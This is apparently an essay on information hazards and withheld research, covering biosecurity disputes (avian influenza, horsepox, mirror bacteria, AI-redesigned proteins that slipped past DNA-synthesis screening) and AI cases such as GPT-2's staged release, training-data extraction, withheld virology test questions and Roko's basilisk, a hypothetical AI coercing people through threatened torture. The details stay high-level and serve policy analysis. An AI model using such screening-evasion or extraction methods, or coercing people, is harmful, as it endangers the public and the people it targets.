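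The mousepox experiment was among the cases that led to the Fink report of 2004, written by a National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink. The report listed seven kinds of experiments that deserved review before they began, including those that would make a vaccine ineffective or a disease more contagious. The committee also proposed a national advisory board but left decisions about publication to scientists and journals. A group of journal editors had already announced in 2003 that they would sometimes modify or reject a paper if its potential harm outweighed its benefit.

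American scientists had the idea of dual-use research, a list of worrying experiments and a case for early review seven years before Bostrom's paper. They also worked under a strong presumption against government control. Under a 1985 presidential directive, fundamental research was to remain unrestricted as far as possible, and officials who wanted to restrict it generally had to classify it.

### Two papers on avian influenza

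The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the Fink committee had proposed, faced its best-known case in 2011. In September, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had made H5N1 avian influenza contagious among laboratory mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion through a different experiment. H5N1 rarely spreads between people, but 454 of the 860 laboratory-confirmed human cases between 2003 and 2018 were fatal.

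In December 2011, the board recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Lewis and colleagues oversimplify this as advice not to publish. Influenza researchers suspended such experiments the next month. In March 2012, after reading revised manuscripts, the board unanimously supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

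The plan to leave out the details failed partly because nobody had a system for sending them to the influenza laboratories and health officials who might need them. Somebody would have had to decide quickly which scientists in which countries qualified, while the virus was still circulating. Classification was unsuitable because scientists in several countries already knew the results. The Dutch government instead used export law to make Fouchier obtain a license before he sent his revised paper to an American journal.

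Opponents of the research thought the scientists were creating the risk they claimed to be studying, and that the published sequences would make a damaging strain much easier to build. Defenders replied that all the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in nature, though not together in one strain, so health officials needed to know which ones to look for. Lewis and colleagues consider this a dilemma, because publishing helps a deliberate attacker, while withholding makes it harder to notice a dangerous natural strain. The defenders' argument depends on good surveillance, however, because a list of mutations does little good in a country that examines few samples. A strain without those mutations could also be dangerous.

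Months of argument also publicized the result far beyond the readership of two virology papers. Lewis and colleagues warn about this kind of dispute late in the process. The American government responded with a policy on earlier review. According to *New Policy on Mitigating Risks of Bio Research* (Aftergood, 2012), the policy covered 15 agents and toxins and let officials classify a worrying project or end its funding. A list of agents is easy to apply, but it can miss dangerous information that comes from work on agents not listed, such as mousepox.

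### A toxin that an existing antitoxin could treat

In 2013, two papers from California described what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, called type H. They reported that the antitoxins for the seven known types did not neutralize it. The researchers asked the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* to let them publish without depositing the toxin's genetic sequence in a public database. The editors agreed because no antitoxin for type H existed yet.

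When other laboratories obtained the bacterium, their tests contradicted both claims. The toxin was less different from the known types than the papers had suggested, and an existing antitoxin worked against it. The correction appeared about two years after the original papers. Withholding the sequence had limited how many groups could look for a treatment and made the mistake harder to find.

Of these disputes, this one gives the clearest evidence that secrecy did harm, because someone later tested the claim that had justified it. It is less clear how much of the delay the missing sequence caused, since the decisive tests used the bacterium itself and slow sharing of samples might have held them up anyway. Paul Keim, who had led the advisory board during the influenza dispute, warned in a commentary on the reassessment that it is unethical to impede competitors "for personal, professional,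 or commercial motives", which a claim of danger could conceal.

The case also complicates the advice to be cautious when a hazard is uncertain. Withholding the sequence seemed cautious in 2013, but it prolonged the uncertainty. Lewis and colleagues consider information that clarifies a hazard very valuable, and they think at least limited disclosure might have been better here. The worst plausible outcome was a new terrorist weapon rather than a global catastrophe, since even state programs had struggled to spread lethal toxins over large areas. The journal could, for instance, have required the researchers to send the sequence and samples promptly to a few laboratories equipped to test antitoxins.

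### Horsepox

In January 2018, David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta published a paper on making horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is not known to endanger people, but it is related to smallpox, and critics feared that the paper would help someone recreate smallpox. Evans's team presented the work as a step toward a better vaccine, but the critics doubted that this benefit justified the risk, since safer smallpox vaccines already existed. Two journals had declined the paper before it went to *PLOS ONE*, which accepted it after the journal's dual-use committee concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks.

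By then, the most important fact was already public, because Evans had described the work to a World Health Organization committee in 2016 and the press had reported it in 2017. In Bostrom's terms, those reports had already created the idea hazard, so the journals could decide only about the remaining data hazard. One journal's acceptance was also enough to get the paper published after two others had rejected it, much as one laboratory in Paris could defeat Szilard's plan for secrecy in 1939.

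### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Known organisms build their proteins from one form and their DNA from one form. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create one, and released a technical report of about 300 pages. They feared that the immune defenses of people, animals and plants might largely fail to recognize such a bacterium, which could then spread unchecked. They thought making one was probably at least a decade away.

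A long public report on how an organism could cause a catastrophe is an obvious attention hazard. A magazine had described the danger of mirror cells as early as 2010, but few people had taken notice. The 2024 warning made headlines and carried the authority of prominent scientists, including Nobel laureates. The publicity was worrying because, in a memo, al-Qaeda's leadership had attributed its interest in biological weapons to its enemies' repeated expressions of concern about them.

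The scientists who warned publicly about mirror bacteria had good reason to speak out. The people most likely to create a mirror bacterium were well-meaning scientists, and one of those who gave the warning, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had worked toward a mirror cell herself. A private campaign might have reached the leading laboratories, but it would have missed students choosing a field and funders who had never heard of the problem. If everyone had kept quiet, scientists might have kept solving the hardest steps and publishing the solutions. A terrorist group could do almost nothing with the idea for years. By the standard of Lewis and colleagues, the warning seems to have helped defenders more than attackers. That advantage will shrink if the work becomes easy enough for a small group.

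Some researchers thought the danger was remote and worried that alarm would hold back work on individual mirror-image molecules, which might make longer-lasting drugs. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester during 2025 to discuss which research should stop and which should continue. In July 2026, the American government added the creation of mirror organisms, in a footnote, to its list of research it won't fund. The footnote doesn't mention individual mirror molecules or the intermediate steps, although most of the scientific disagreement is about these.

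The warning probably contributed to the ban, which came 19 months later. Any harm from the warning would take much longer to appear. A government that became interested in mirror bacteria because of it would have no reason to say so, and might need ten years or more to produce anything.

### Managed access to a protein-design study

Companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous requests, mainly by comparing each order with known sequences. A team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft found that freely available AI tools could redesign proteins of concern so that the screening software often missed them. The team worked on the problem with DNA companies and biosecurity organizations in what they called the Paraphrase Project. They kept it confidential until the companies had better software, as computer-security researchers do with a newly discovered flaw. Industry members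 learned of the problem and the remedy in about July 2024, and *Science* published the study in October 2025.

In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann recalled that the main screening companies had fixed the original flaw within a week or two, and that he and Horvitz had written a first paper within a month. The team then spent one and a half to two years deciding what to disclose. Some advisers urged full openness so that others could check and extend the work, while other advisers urged restraint. When the team members submitted a paper that explained what they had left out, the peer reviewers asked for some of the missing details.

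The solution was managed access. As Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains, a researcher who wants the restricted material applies to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, and gives a name, an affiliation and an intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant access. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to share the material.

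Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS, one of the study's authors, described the criteria in the podcast. The team asked whether publishing each item would give an attacker more help than tools anyone could already download. It sorted the items that might do so into three tiers. The first holds the redesigned sequences, the second adds a record of whether the screening software caught them, and the third, the most restricted, holds the code. The committee assumes that most applicants should get access and looks for reasons to refuse. Applicants need a reason for wanting the material and a recognizable institution, or a good explanation for not having one. Those who are refused receive the reasons and can dispute them.

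This arrangement made the study more open than simple redaction would have. Alexanian said that the published paper restored a lot of the information missing from the December 2024 preprint. The arrangement also made it possible to give details to some people without giving them to everyone, which the influenza board had no way to do in 2011. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access as a way to manage an information hazard. Medical researchers already knew the method because they have long applied to committees for access to patients' genetic data.

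The system's independence is open to question because an IBBIS employee helped write the study, Microsoft paid for the system with an endowment, and refused applicants appeal to the same organization that refused them. Wittmann's team included rules for releasing material once it is no longer sensitive and for transferring the system to another body if IBBIS closes. Both accounts date from the launch, so they describe the rules but not how the committee has applied them. Counts of applications, refusals and delays would show more about whether the system works.

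Other organizations have proposed similar arrangements. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) that access depend on how risky the tool is and whether the user is legitimate. Legitimate users are easiest to recognize when they work at famous universities. CEPI, which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, says a key challenge is ensuring that responsible users anywhere in the world can get what they need, and proposes setting clear, objective criteria in advance.

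Another difficulty is that restrictions could delay research in an emergency. *Science* also published a proposal to assign biological data to security levels. In a blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher suggests that such a system, had it existed in early 2020, might have restricted much of the early research on how mutations affected the virus's ability to enter cells and escape antibodies. Vaccine developers would presumably have qualified for access, but the committee would have had to process a large number of applications when a delay of days mattered most.

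### Forms and scores at RAND

A research institute can also decide what to withhold before any journal is involved. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes such a procedure for the Meselson Center, which studies biological threats at the American research organization RAND. Much of the center's work involves no laboratory experiments, so the government's lists of dangerous agents are of little use to it.

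The project leader submits a short form with the proposal, describing what hazardous information the project might produce, who could misuse it, and what benefits the world would lose without it. This form takes less than half an hour to fill in. A longer form follows within eight weeks of the start or by the project's midpoint, whichever is sooner, and the team repeats both forms at the end. The procedure applies the advice to anticipate hazards and allows for results that nobody foresaw.

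The leader also scores the likelihood and the consequences of misuse from 1 to 5. A grid converts the two scores into one of four outcomes:

| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restriction |
| Intermediate | Publish, but leave out hazardous methods or data |
| High | Do the research, but share results only with people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

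For example, a project with a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 falls in the intermediate group. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that the grid is least reliable for rare catastrophes. A 0.01 percent chance and a 1 percent chance can receive the same score, but if misuse would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 100 at the lower probability and 10,000 at the higher. Atanda and colleagues recommend judging such projects more carefully, if necessary by calculating expected harm directly. This is sensible, but it means the scores are least useful for the cases that most worry biosecurity researchers.

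The center's leaders make the final decision. They can consult a board that includes outside experts, but they don't have to follow its advice. Atanda and colleagues tried the questions on invented scenarios and some RAND projects. In their preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, they don't report how many projects ended up in each group or whether different reviewers gave similar scores. Without those results, it is hard to tell whether the procedure improves decisions or mainly records them.

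### American policy in 2026

On 20 July 2026, the White House approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It replaces a 2024 policy on dual-use research and dangerous pathogens, according to a summary by ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which means work that makes a biological agent more harmful in one of seven listed ways and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". It also bans funding for life-science research in countries that the government considers a concern.

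Scientists must state in writing whether a proposal falls into a restricted category. If a project might produce one of the seven outcomes, the scientist's institution assesses the risks and benefits, and a single national review body advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. A scientist whose work unexpectedly falls into a restricted category must stop and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that fails to recognize and report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

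The policy controls publication much less tightly than research. Journals "should consider" special review for papers on potentially dangerous work, and authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks. Funding agencies can set conditions on how scientists share information, but the journal still decides whether to print a paper. ASPR states that the government doesn't intend to impede the publication of basic or applied research.

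The policy has had a mixed reception. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will confuse scientists about what the government will fund. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports experts' concern that the limits could weaken preparation for outbreaks, and says the policy takes effect in mid-November 2026. The complaint about wording seems justified. The policy bans research with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome but allows, after review, research that "could potentially" lead to one, and scientists often can't tell which category an experiment falls into before doing it.

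### What the new term added

The American rules draw more on the Fink report than on Bostrom. Five of the seven outcomes on the 2026 list, including resistance to treatment and a wider range of hosts, closely match experiments on Fink's list of seven. Review before the work begins also comes from Fink. The influenza board and the botulinum editors reasoned in terms of dual-use research, and Lewis and colleagues applied the term "information hazard" to those decisions years later. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that even the definition of an "information hazard of concern" used at RAND is synonymous with the government's definition of dual-use research of concern.

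The concept has made more difference to work outside such lists. The warning about mirror bacteria reported no experiment on a dangerous organism, and Wittmann's team did its redesigns on computers. Dual-use policy is mostly about whether an experiment should go ahead, but the difficult questions for these projects were how much attention to draw to a danger and who should see which details. Bostrom's categories of attention hazard and data hazard describe those questions well, although experienced editors had dealt with similar ones before they had these terms.

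The new policy leaves most of this area to researchers and journals. It exempts purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents, unless an institution, country or person of concern is involved. Controls apply once somebody proposes to make the design, so the DNA companies' checks matter more. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reports that from 13 October 2026 the federal standard for those checks will require companies to look for sequences that do something dangerous, rather than sequences that resemble something on a list. That change addresses the weakness Wittmann's team found, but as of 2 October the government had not issued its promised guidance on how to comply.

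## Withheld research in artificial intelligence

Biologists had lists of dangerous experiments and committees to review them before most artificial intelligence researchers had considered withholding results. AI researchers usually posted their papers online for anyone to read, often with the code. In February 2018, Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors questioned this practice in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how criminals, governments and others might exploit the technology. They suggested assessing risks before publication in areas of special concern and sharing some work only with people who met certain conditions, much like managed access in biology. They presented these as ideas to explore and didn't say which results were too dangerous to publish.

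### MIRI's private research

MIRI, the research institute that had published Grace's study of Szilard, adopted a much stricter rule nine months later. MIRI (2018) announced in a November 2018 strategy update that most of its research was now "nondisclosed-by-default". A result would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release it, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

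MIRI worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Its researchers thought people were still too confused about basic concepts, such as what it means for a machine to aim at something, to solve the problem directly. Nate Soares, who led the institute, saw a risk in clearing up this confusion, because a better understanding of how to aim a powerful machine might also help people build one.

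Soares used two pieces of mathematics to illustrate the uncertainty about publishing MIRI's research. Interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster, so publishing it could hardly speed up AI. Probability theory can't sort pictures of cats on its own, but researchers relied on it to develop methods that can. If MIRI's results were like interval arithmetic, the institute should spread them widely. If they were more like probability theory, publishing them might bring dangerous systems closer. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind a result would be, so he favored delays, possibly very long ones. He also thought the danger mattered less if advanced AI was already close, because other researchers would have little time to build on the ideas.

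In Bostrom's terms, MIRI feared an idea hazard that would lead to a development hazard. The update mentions Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* but not his 2011 paper or the term "information hazard", so MIRI's argument only resembles his typology.

Most of MIRI's other reasons concerned getting work done. Explaining half-formed ideas takes time, and few outsiders could use them. Soares also reported that he and other researchers had avoided ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked. They said they could think more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that the discussions would stay private. The new rule let them discuss an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers only if they wanted to publish it. This benefit is plausible, but the evidence for it is the staff's own impressions, and retreats also free people from ordinary distractions.

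Soares expected withholding research to have substantial drawbacks. He thought MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get outside criticism, and that the longer it withheld a result, the more likely someone else would waste effort rediscovering it.

In December 2020, MIRI reported that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as the institute's main effort. Secrecy did not necessarily cause the failure. In 2018 Soares had called the work "blue sky" research, which often fails even when done openly. Outside critics might have found a flaw sooner, but MIRI had not released the technical details, so outsiders can't judge whether there was one. Some former employees later criticized the secrecy, mainly for its effects on staff.

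By January 2024, MIRI had put policy and communications ahead of research. Its leaders had come to think that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and they wanted governments to stop the development of the most advanced systems. In 2018, Soares had insisted that MIRI's alignment research did not mean outreach, but in September 2025 he and Yudkowsky published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI had reversed its priorities more than its principles, because an organization can publicize a danger while keeping quiet about techniques that might increase it.

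### The staged release of GPT-2

The best-known dispute about withholding AI research began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text. The model could write fairly coherent passages on almost any subject. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model but held back the full one. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited "concerns about malicious applications" and called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In computer security, responsible disclosure means telling a program's maker about a flaw before telling the public.

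OpenAI then released larger versions over nine months. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from three of them:

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to study the risks and benefits of each version before deciding on the next. OpenAI also gave the unreleased model to four groups of university researchers. The third version scored clearly higher for credibility than the second, but the fourth scored only slightly higher than the third, and OpenAI said that this small increase made it more inclined to release the full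 model.

Other findings were less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for several extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the text written by the largest model, but OpenAI did not think the detector was accurate enough to use alone. Suppose it also correctly identifies 95 percent of human writing, and that a machine wrote one message in every hundred. Among 10,000 messages, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so people would have written about five in six of the flagged messages. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a usable detector would probably need to be right at least 99.9 percent of the time. At that accuracy, it would correctly flag about 100 messages and wrongly flag about 10.

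By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Solaiman and colleagues monitored online forums and found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but these people showed little technical understanding and no sign that they could carry out their plans. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussions to press coverage of the first announcement. If they were right, OpenAI's warning created a small attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, although they don't cite him.

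The announcement drew a lot of criticism. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created a widely used machine learning library, and others called the decision irresponsible and a publicity stunt that spread fear. Other researchers complained that they couldn't fully check OpenAI's results without the model. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, answered that AI researchers would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and OpenAI was creating one.

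Some critics argued, largely correctly, that withholding GPT-2 was futile because others could build it. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. None of these groups had yet released a full-size model, but two master's students at Brown University published their own version later that month. OpenAI's decision therefore kept a model like GPT-2 from the public for about six months.

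The lack of misuse during those months may be due to the delay, or GPT-2 may not have been useful enough to tempt anyone. No major campaign of abuse seems to have come to light after the full release either, which favors the second explanation. Clark's defense doesn't depend on how dangerous GPT-2 was, since people can practice a procedure on a harmless case. But a warning that proves exaggerated may make the next one less credible.

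OpenAI did not return to its earlier openness. In 2020, it offered GPT-3, the next model, only through an online service that let it vet users and revoke their access. In 2023, its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design and training methods, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders can't tell from that explanation how much of the secrecy served each purpose.

### Why researchers disagreed

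In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) tried to explain the dispute without taking a side. They argue that people who seem to value openness differently often disagree about facts. Some expect serious misuse, while others worry more that secrecy will concentrate power in a few rich companies and countries. Some think delaying publication gives defenders time to prepare, while others think someone else will soon publish the same thing. People also disagree about how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive, which affects whether it is worth developing rules early.

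Whittlestone and Ovadya also divided openness into content (what researchers release), timing (when they release it) and distribution (who receives it). OpenAI varied all three with GPT-2. It released smaller models first, spread the releases over nine months and gave the full model to its university partners early. Many researchers who think of their work as open already make such choices, for example by publishing a paper without the code needed to reproduce the work. Whittlestone and Ovadya's paper doesn't cite Bostrom, although they had adapted his list earlier that year for their work on synthetic media.

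Whittlestone and Ovadya recommend having established institutions oversee decisions to withhold research, so that companies cannot use safety as an excuse. They do not say who would run or pay for these institutions.

### Weighing attackers against defenders

Many critics of OpenAI borrowed an argument from computer security. Software experts often hold that publishing a flaw makes everyone safer, because attackers will find it anyway and developers can't fix flaws they don't know about. Researchers at the University of Washington used this reasoning to release the code for Grover, a model they built that wrote fake news articles, so that others could study the threat. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first objected that models like GPT-2 were not dangerous enough to withhold. When his team published a similar model, he said that such models should be shared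 because they were dangerous.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examine whether publishing AI research reduces or increases its deliberate misuse, leaving aside the other benefits of science. They argue that publication gives attackers little help if they would have worked out the knowledge themselves or gotten it from each other. The danger also depends on whether attackers can use what they read. Attackers have to notice the paper and understand it, and a paper that contains everything they need is more dangerous than one that also requires money or other expertise. Knowledge meant for defense can help attackers too, since someone who knows how a detector works can learn to avoid it.

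Publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Suppose that 5 percent of novices could use a new technique and none could have invented it. Among competent engineers, 60 percent could use it and 5 percent could have invented it. Among the best government teams, 95 percent could use it and 90 percent could have invented it. Publishing the technique would give it to an additional 5 percent of the novices, 55 percent of the engineers and 5 percent of the government teams. Also releasing working code would mainly help people with less skill, and releasing a trained model would mainly help people who couldn't afford to train one.

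The benefit to defenders depends on whether they already knew about the threat, how many people will work on a defense once they hear of it, whether an effective defense exists, and how easily it can spread. These last two conditions explain most of the difference between software and AI. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The table applies their factors to that case and to an ordinary software flaw:

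| Factor | Software flaw | Imitated voice |
|---|---|---|
| Could attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Often, since flaws are common and fairly easy to find | Some could rebuild the system from a paper, but few would have had the original idea |
| Would defenders already know? | Often not, because a program can hide many flaws | Probably, because large technology companies do similar research |
| Does an effective defense exist? | A patch removes the flaw | People would have to stop trusting familiar voices, or somebody would have to monitor calls |
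| Can the defense spread easily? | Automatic updates can deliver it | Everyone who answers a telephone would need to change their habits |

Detectors are a common answer to this problem, but attackers can use them to test fake material before sending it. When the Grover team discarded the articles its own detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. OpenAI released its GPT-2 detector despite acknowledging a similar risk.

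Software is also unusual among older technologies because a company can fix a flaw in it with an update. In 2003, a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one. A landlord can't update every lock, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, though he had followed the customs of computer security.

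Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would help misuse more than it would prevent it in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their argument that the two fields differ is convincing, because social habits are harder to repair than programs. Their claim about a significant fraction of cases is less convincing, because they offer examples rather than a count and don't say how to weigh a factor that favors attackers against one that favors defenders. They also assume that attacks exploit people's habits, but a model that finds software flaws might help the owners of software as much as intruders.

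Researchers often justify publishing by saying that a rival will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is good advice for people setting a common policy, since every laboratory could otherwise use the others as an excuse, but it is less convincing for one laboratory whose rivals have made no agreement. The Columbia physicists who held back their papers in 1939 gained little, because the Paris group published anyway.

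The paper cites Bostrom's *Information Hazards* only in an appendix, to support the point that technology also does unintended harm. Its analysis of attackers and defenders draws more on computer security, studies of war and the biology article by Lewis and colleagues.

### A different meaning at DeepMind

In 2021, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, applied the term "information hazards" to the output of language models rather than to published research. Their paper *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* lists information hazards as one of six areas of harm, including leaked trade secrets and leaked or inferred private data.

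*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021) found a problem with true text produced by GPT-2, a model OpenAI had delayed releasing largely because of the false text it might produce. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2 and picked out 1,800 passages that the model seemed likely to have memorized. They confirmed that 604 contained text copied from its training data, including some people's names, telephone numbers and email addresses. The text came from public web pages, so this did not expose secrets, but a model trained on private messages could expose them.

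Weidinger and colleagues cite Bostrom, and a leaked address fits his definition well, but they apply the term to only a small part of what he covers. His definition would also include a model's correct explanation of how to carry out a cyberattack, whereas the DeepMind team lists help with cyberattacks under "malicious uses". Bostrom requires the information to be true, which separates cases that may feel the same to a victim. If a model guesses that a man is gay, and his family believes it and rejects him, he has suffered from an information hazard only if the guess is correct.

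The remedies also differ. A scientist worried about a dangerous discovery has to decide whether to publish it, while a company whose model reveals telephone numbers can remove them from the training text or train the model to refuse requests for them, and can do either while making the problem public. The narrower meaning has spread to *Do-Not-Answer* (2023), a set of questions for testing whether models refuse harmful requests, which also uses "information hazards" as a heading. Readers told that a model did well on information hazards therefore need to check whether the test concerned telephone numbers or weapons.

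### Conjecture's internal rules

Most of these proposals concern what a laboratory tells the public. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) also covers what employees may tell each other. Conjecture, then a new alignment company in London, borrowed the word "infohazard" and applied it mainly to discoveries that might hasten artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can. In Bostrom's classification, these would be development hazards. Some of Conjecture's founders came from EleutherAI, an open-source group that had found such information hard to control in a public community.

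The policy classifies projects as secret, private, or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project. A defined group, such as the whole company, may know about a private one, and anyone may know about a public one. If someone on a secret project finds a much cheaper way to train a model, she can't tell a colleague outside the project, even if it would save him months of work. She would first have to ask the person in charge of the project to admit him, and he would then have to keep the secret too.

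Conjecture posted the policy on LessWrong after getting comments from Yudkowsky and researchers at several other organizations, and acknowledged that it depended on mutual trust. One reader objected that the document described a process but not how to recognize an infohazard. The policy listed a few things to presume dangerous and left other decisions to project leaders and a coordinator. This is a weakness, because two careful leaders could classify the same discovery differently. But a precise public list of dangerous discoveries would show competitors where to look.

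Keeping projects apart also makes it harder for people to learn from each other's mistakes, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found in weapons programs. Conjecture has not published evidence of how often its rules prevented a leak or how much work they delayed. Anthropic, a larger AI company, has described a less rigid approach. It weighs each release's benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI, and has a formal infohazard review for difficult cases.

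### Withheld tests and a disclosure ladder

As AI models became more capable, the dispute extended to the tests that measure how dangerous they are. In April 2025, Jasper Götting and colleagues at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and other organizations introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about solving practical problems in a virus laboratory. Expert virologists scored 22.1 percent on average on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent. The team published the scores but kept the full set of questions private because they could be misused.

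Keeping the questions private limits the data hazard but not the idea hazard, since an attacker can learn from the scores alone that a language model might help. The team still had good reason to publish the scores, because AI companies and governments needed to know that models had reached this level before they could decide on safeguards. Secrecy also keeps the test useful, since a model trained on published answers could score well without understanding the subject. But independent researchers can't easily check whether the questions are fair or measure skills an attacker would need.

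Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a general procedure for such decisions. He wants safety researchers to publish their code, data and methods by default, and to justify any exception. His "disclosure ladder" has four levels:

| Level | What researchers release |
|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where the law allows, testing methods and overall results |
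| L1, redacted | The same, without dangerous prompts, attack details or the model itself |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, but only to vetted outsiders |
| L3, delayed | A notice and explanation now, and the material once the risk has fallen |

L1 restricts content, L2 restricts distribution and L3 restricts timing, which are the three dimensions that Whittlestone and Ovadya had separated. The levels therefore do not really form a single scale, and no single level can describe a plan that combines them. For example, a team might sensibly publish a redacted paper now, give the details to a few outside testers and release everything in a year.

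The proposal also assigns the decision to a committee, whereas most earlier ones left open who decides. The committee includes the project's leader, an independent safety reviewer and at least one outside expert. It must record who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether redaction or limited access would be enough, which level applies, and when to reconsider. The members sign a public log entry that names the kinds of material withheld. Anyone can challenge the decision, and at least half of those hearing the challenge must be new to the case. Navaie wants a permanent body with recorded minutes, like the boards that approve medical experiments, for claims that a company uses to justify releasing a system.

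Naming the members and setting a review date would make it harder to withhold an embarrassing result by claiming it is dangerous. But a log entry would also disclose that research is missing, and Flerov inferred the American bomb project from missing papers. If an entry records that a team has withheld its attack prompts, attackers learn that such prompts exist and work. Navaie thinks a bare notice reveals too little to defeat the restriction. That is probably true for popular AI models, since many people are already looking for ways to attack them, but it may not be true for an obscure danger that nobody else has considered.

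Navaie takes only the vocabulary of information hazards from Bostrom. The 2011 work by Bostrom in his bibliography is a set of lecture notes on controlling advanced AI, not the paper that introduced the term.

He has not yet tested the committee, but he has tested a scoring system for the wider proposal on eight influential papers, three of which a second person also scored. In a separate pilot study of ten alignment papers, he found that none cited an independent check of its main claim. A sample this small, coded by one person, can't establish how rare these checks are. If they are as rare as the pilot suggests, publishing the evidence doesn't ensure that anyone will examine it. Giving withheld material to a few outsiders who agree to test it could then produce more scrutiny than an open release that nobody checks.

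## Testimony and surveys on secrecy in existential-risk communities

The written rules of MIRI, Conjecture and others show what they hoped secrecy would achieve. People who have worked under such rules, or under the looser customs that grew up around them, can describe how secrecy affected them and their work. Most of those who have spoken publicly belong to, or work near, two overlapping communities, effective altruism and LessWrong. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of them give priority to preventing human extinction. LessWrong is a site, founded by Yudkowsky, where many of the same people discuss reasoning and the dangers of AI.

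Their testimony is first-hand, but they volunteered it, and people with a grievance have more reason to speak than people who found the rules tolerable. Like the historical records, their accounts leave out any attacks that secrecy prevented. Testimony can therefore show how secrecy does harm, but not whether its benefits outweighed that harm.

### Roko's basilisk

In 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument that supposedly endangered anyone who read it. LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* outlines the reasoning and explains the name, which comes from a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. Suppose a very powerful AI will exist one day and would prefer to have existed sooner. It can't change the past, but people in the past can try to predict what it will do. If they expect it to torture everyone who imagined it and didn't help to build it, some of them will help. Roko argued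 that the AI would therefore have an incentive to carry out the torture. A person who had never thought of the AI couldn't respond to the threat, so it would have no reason to punish her.

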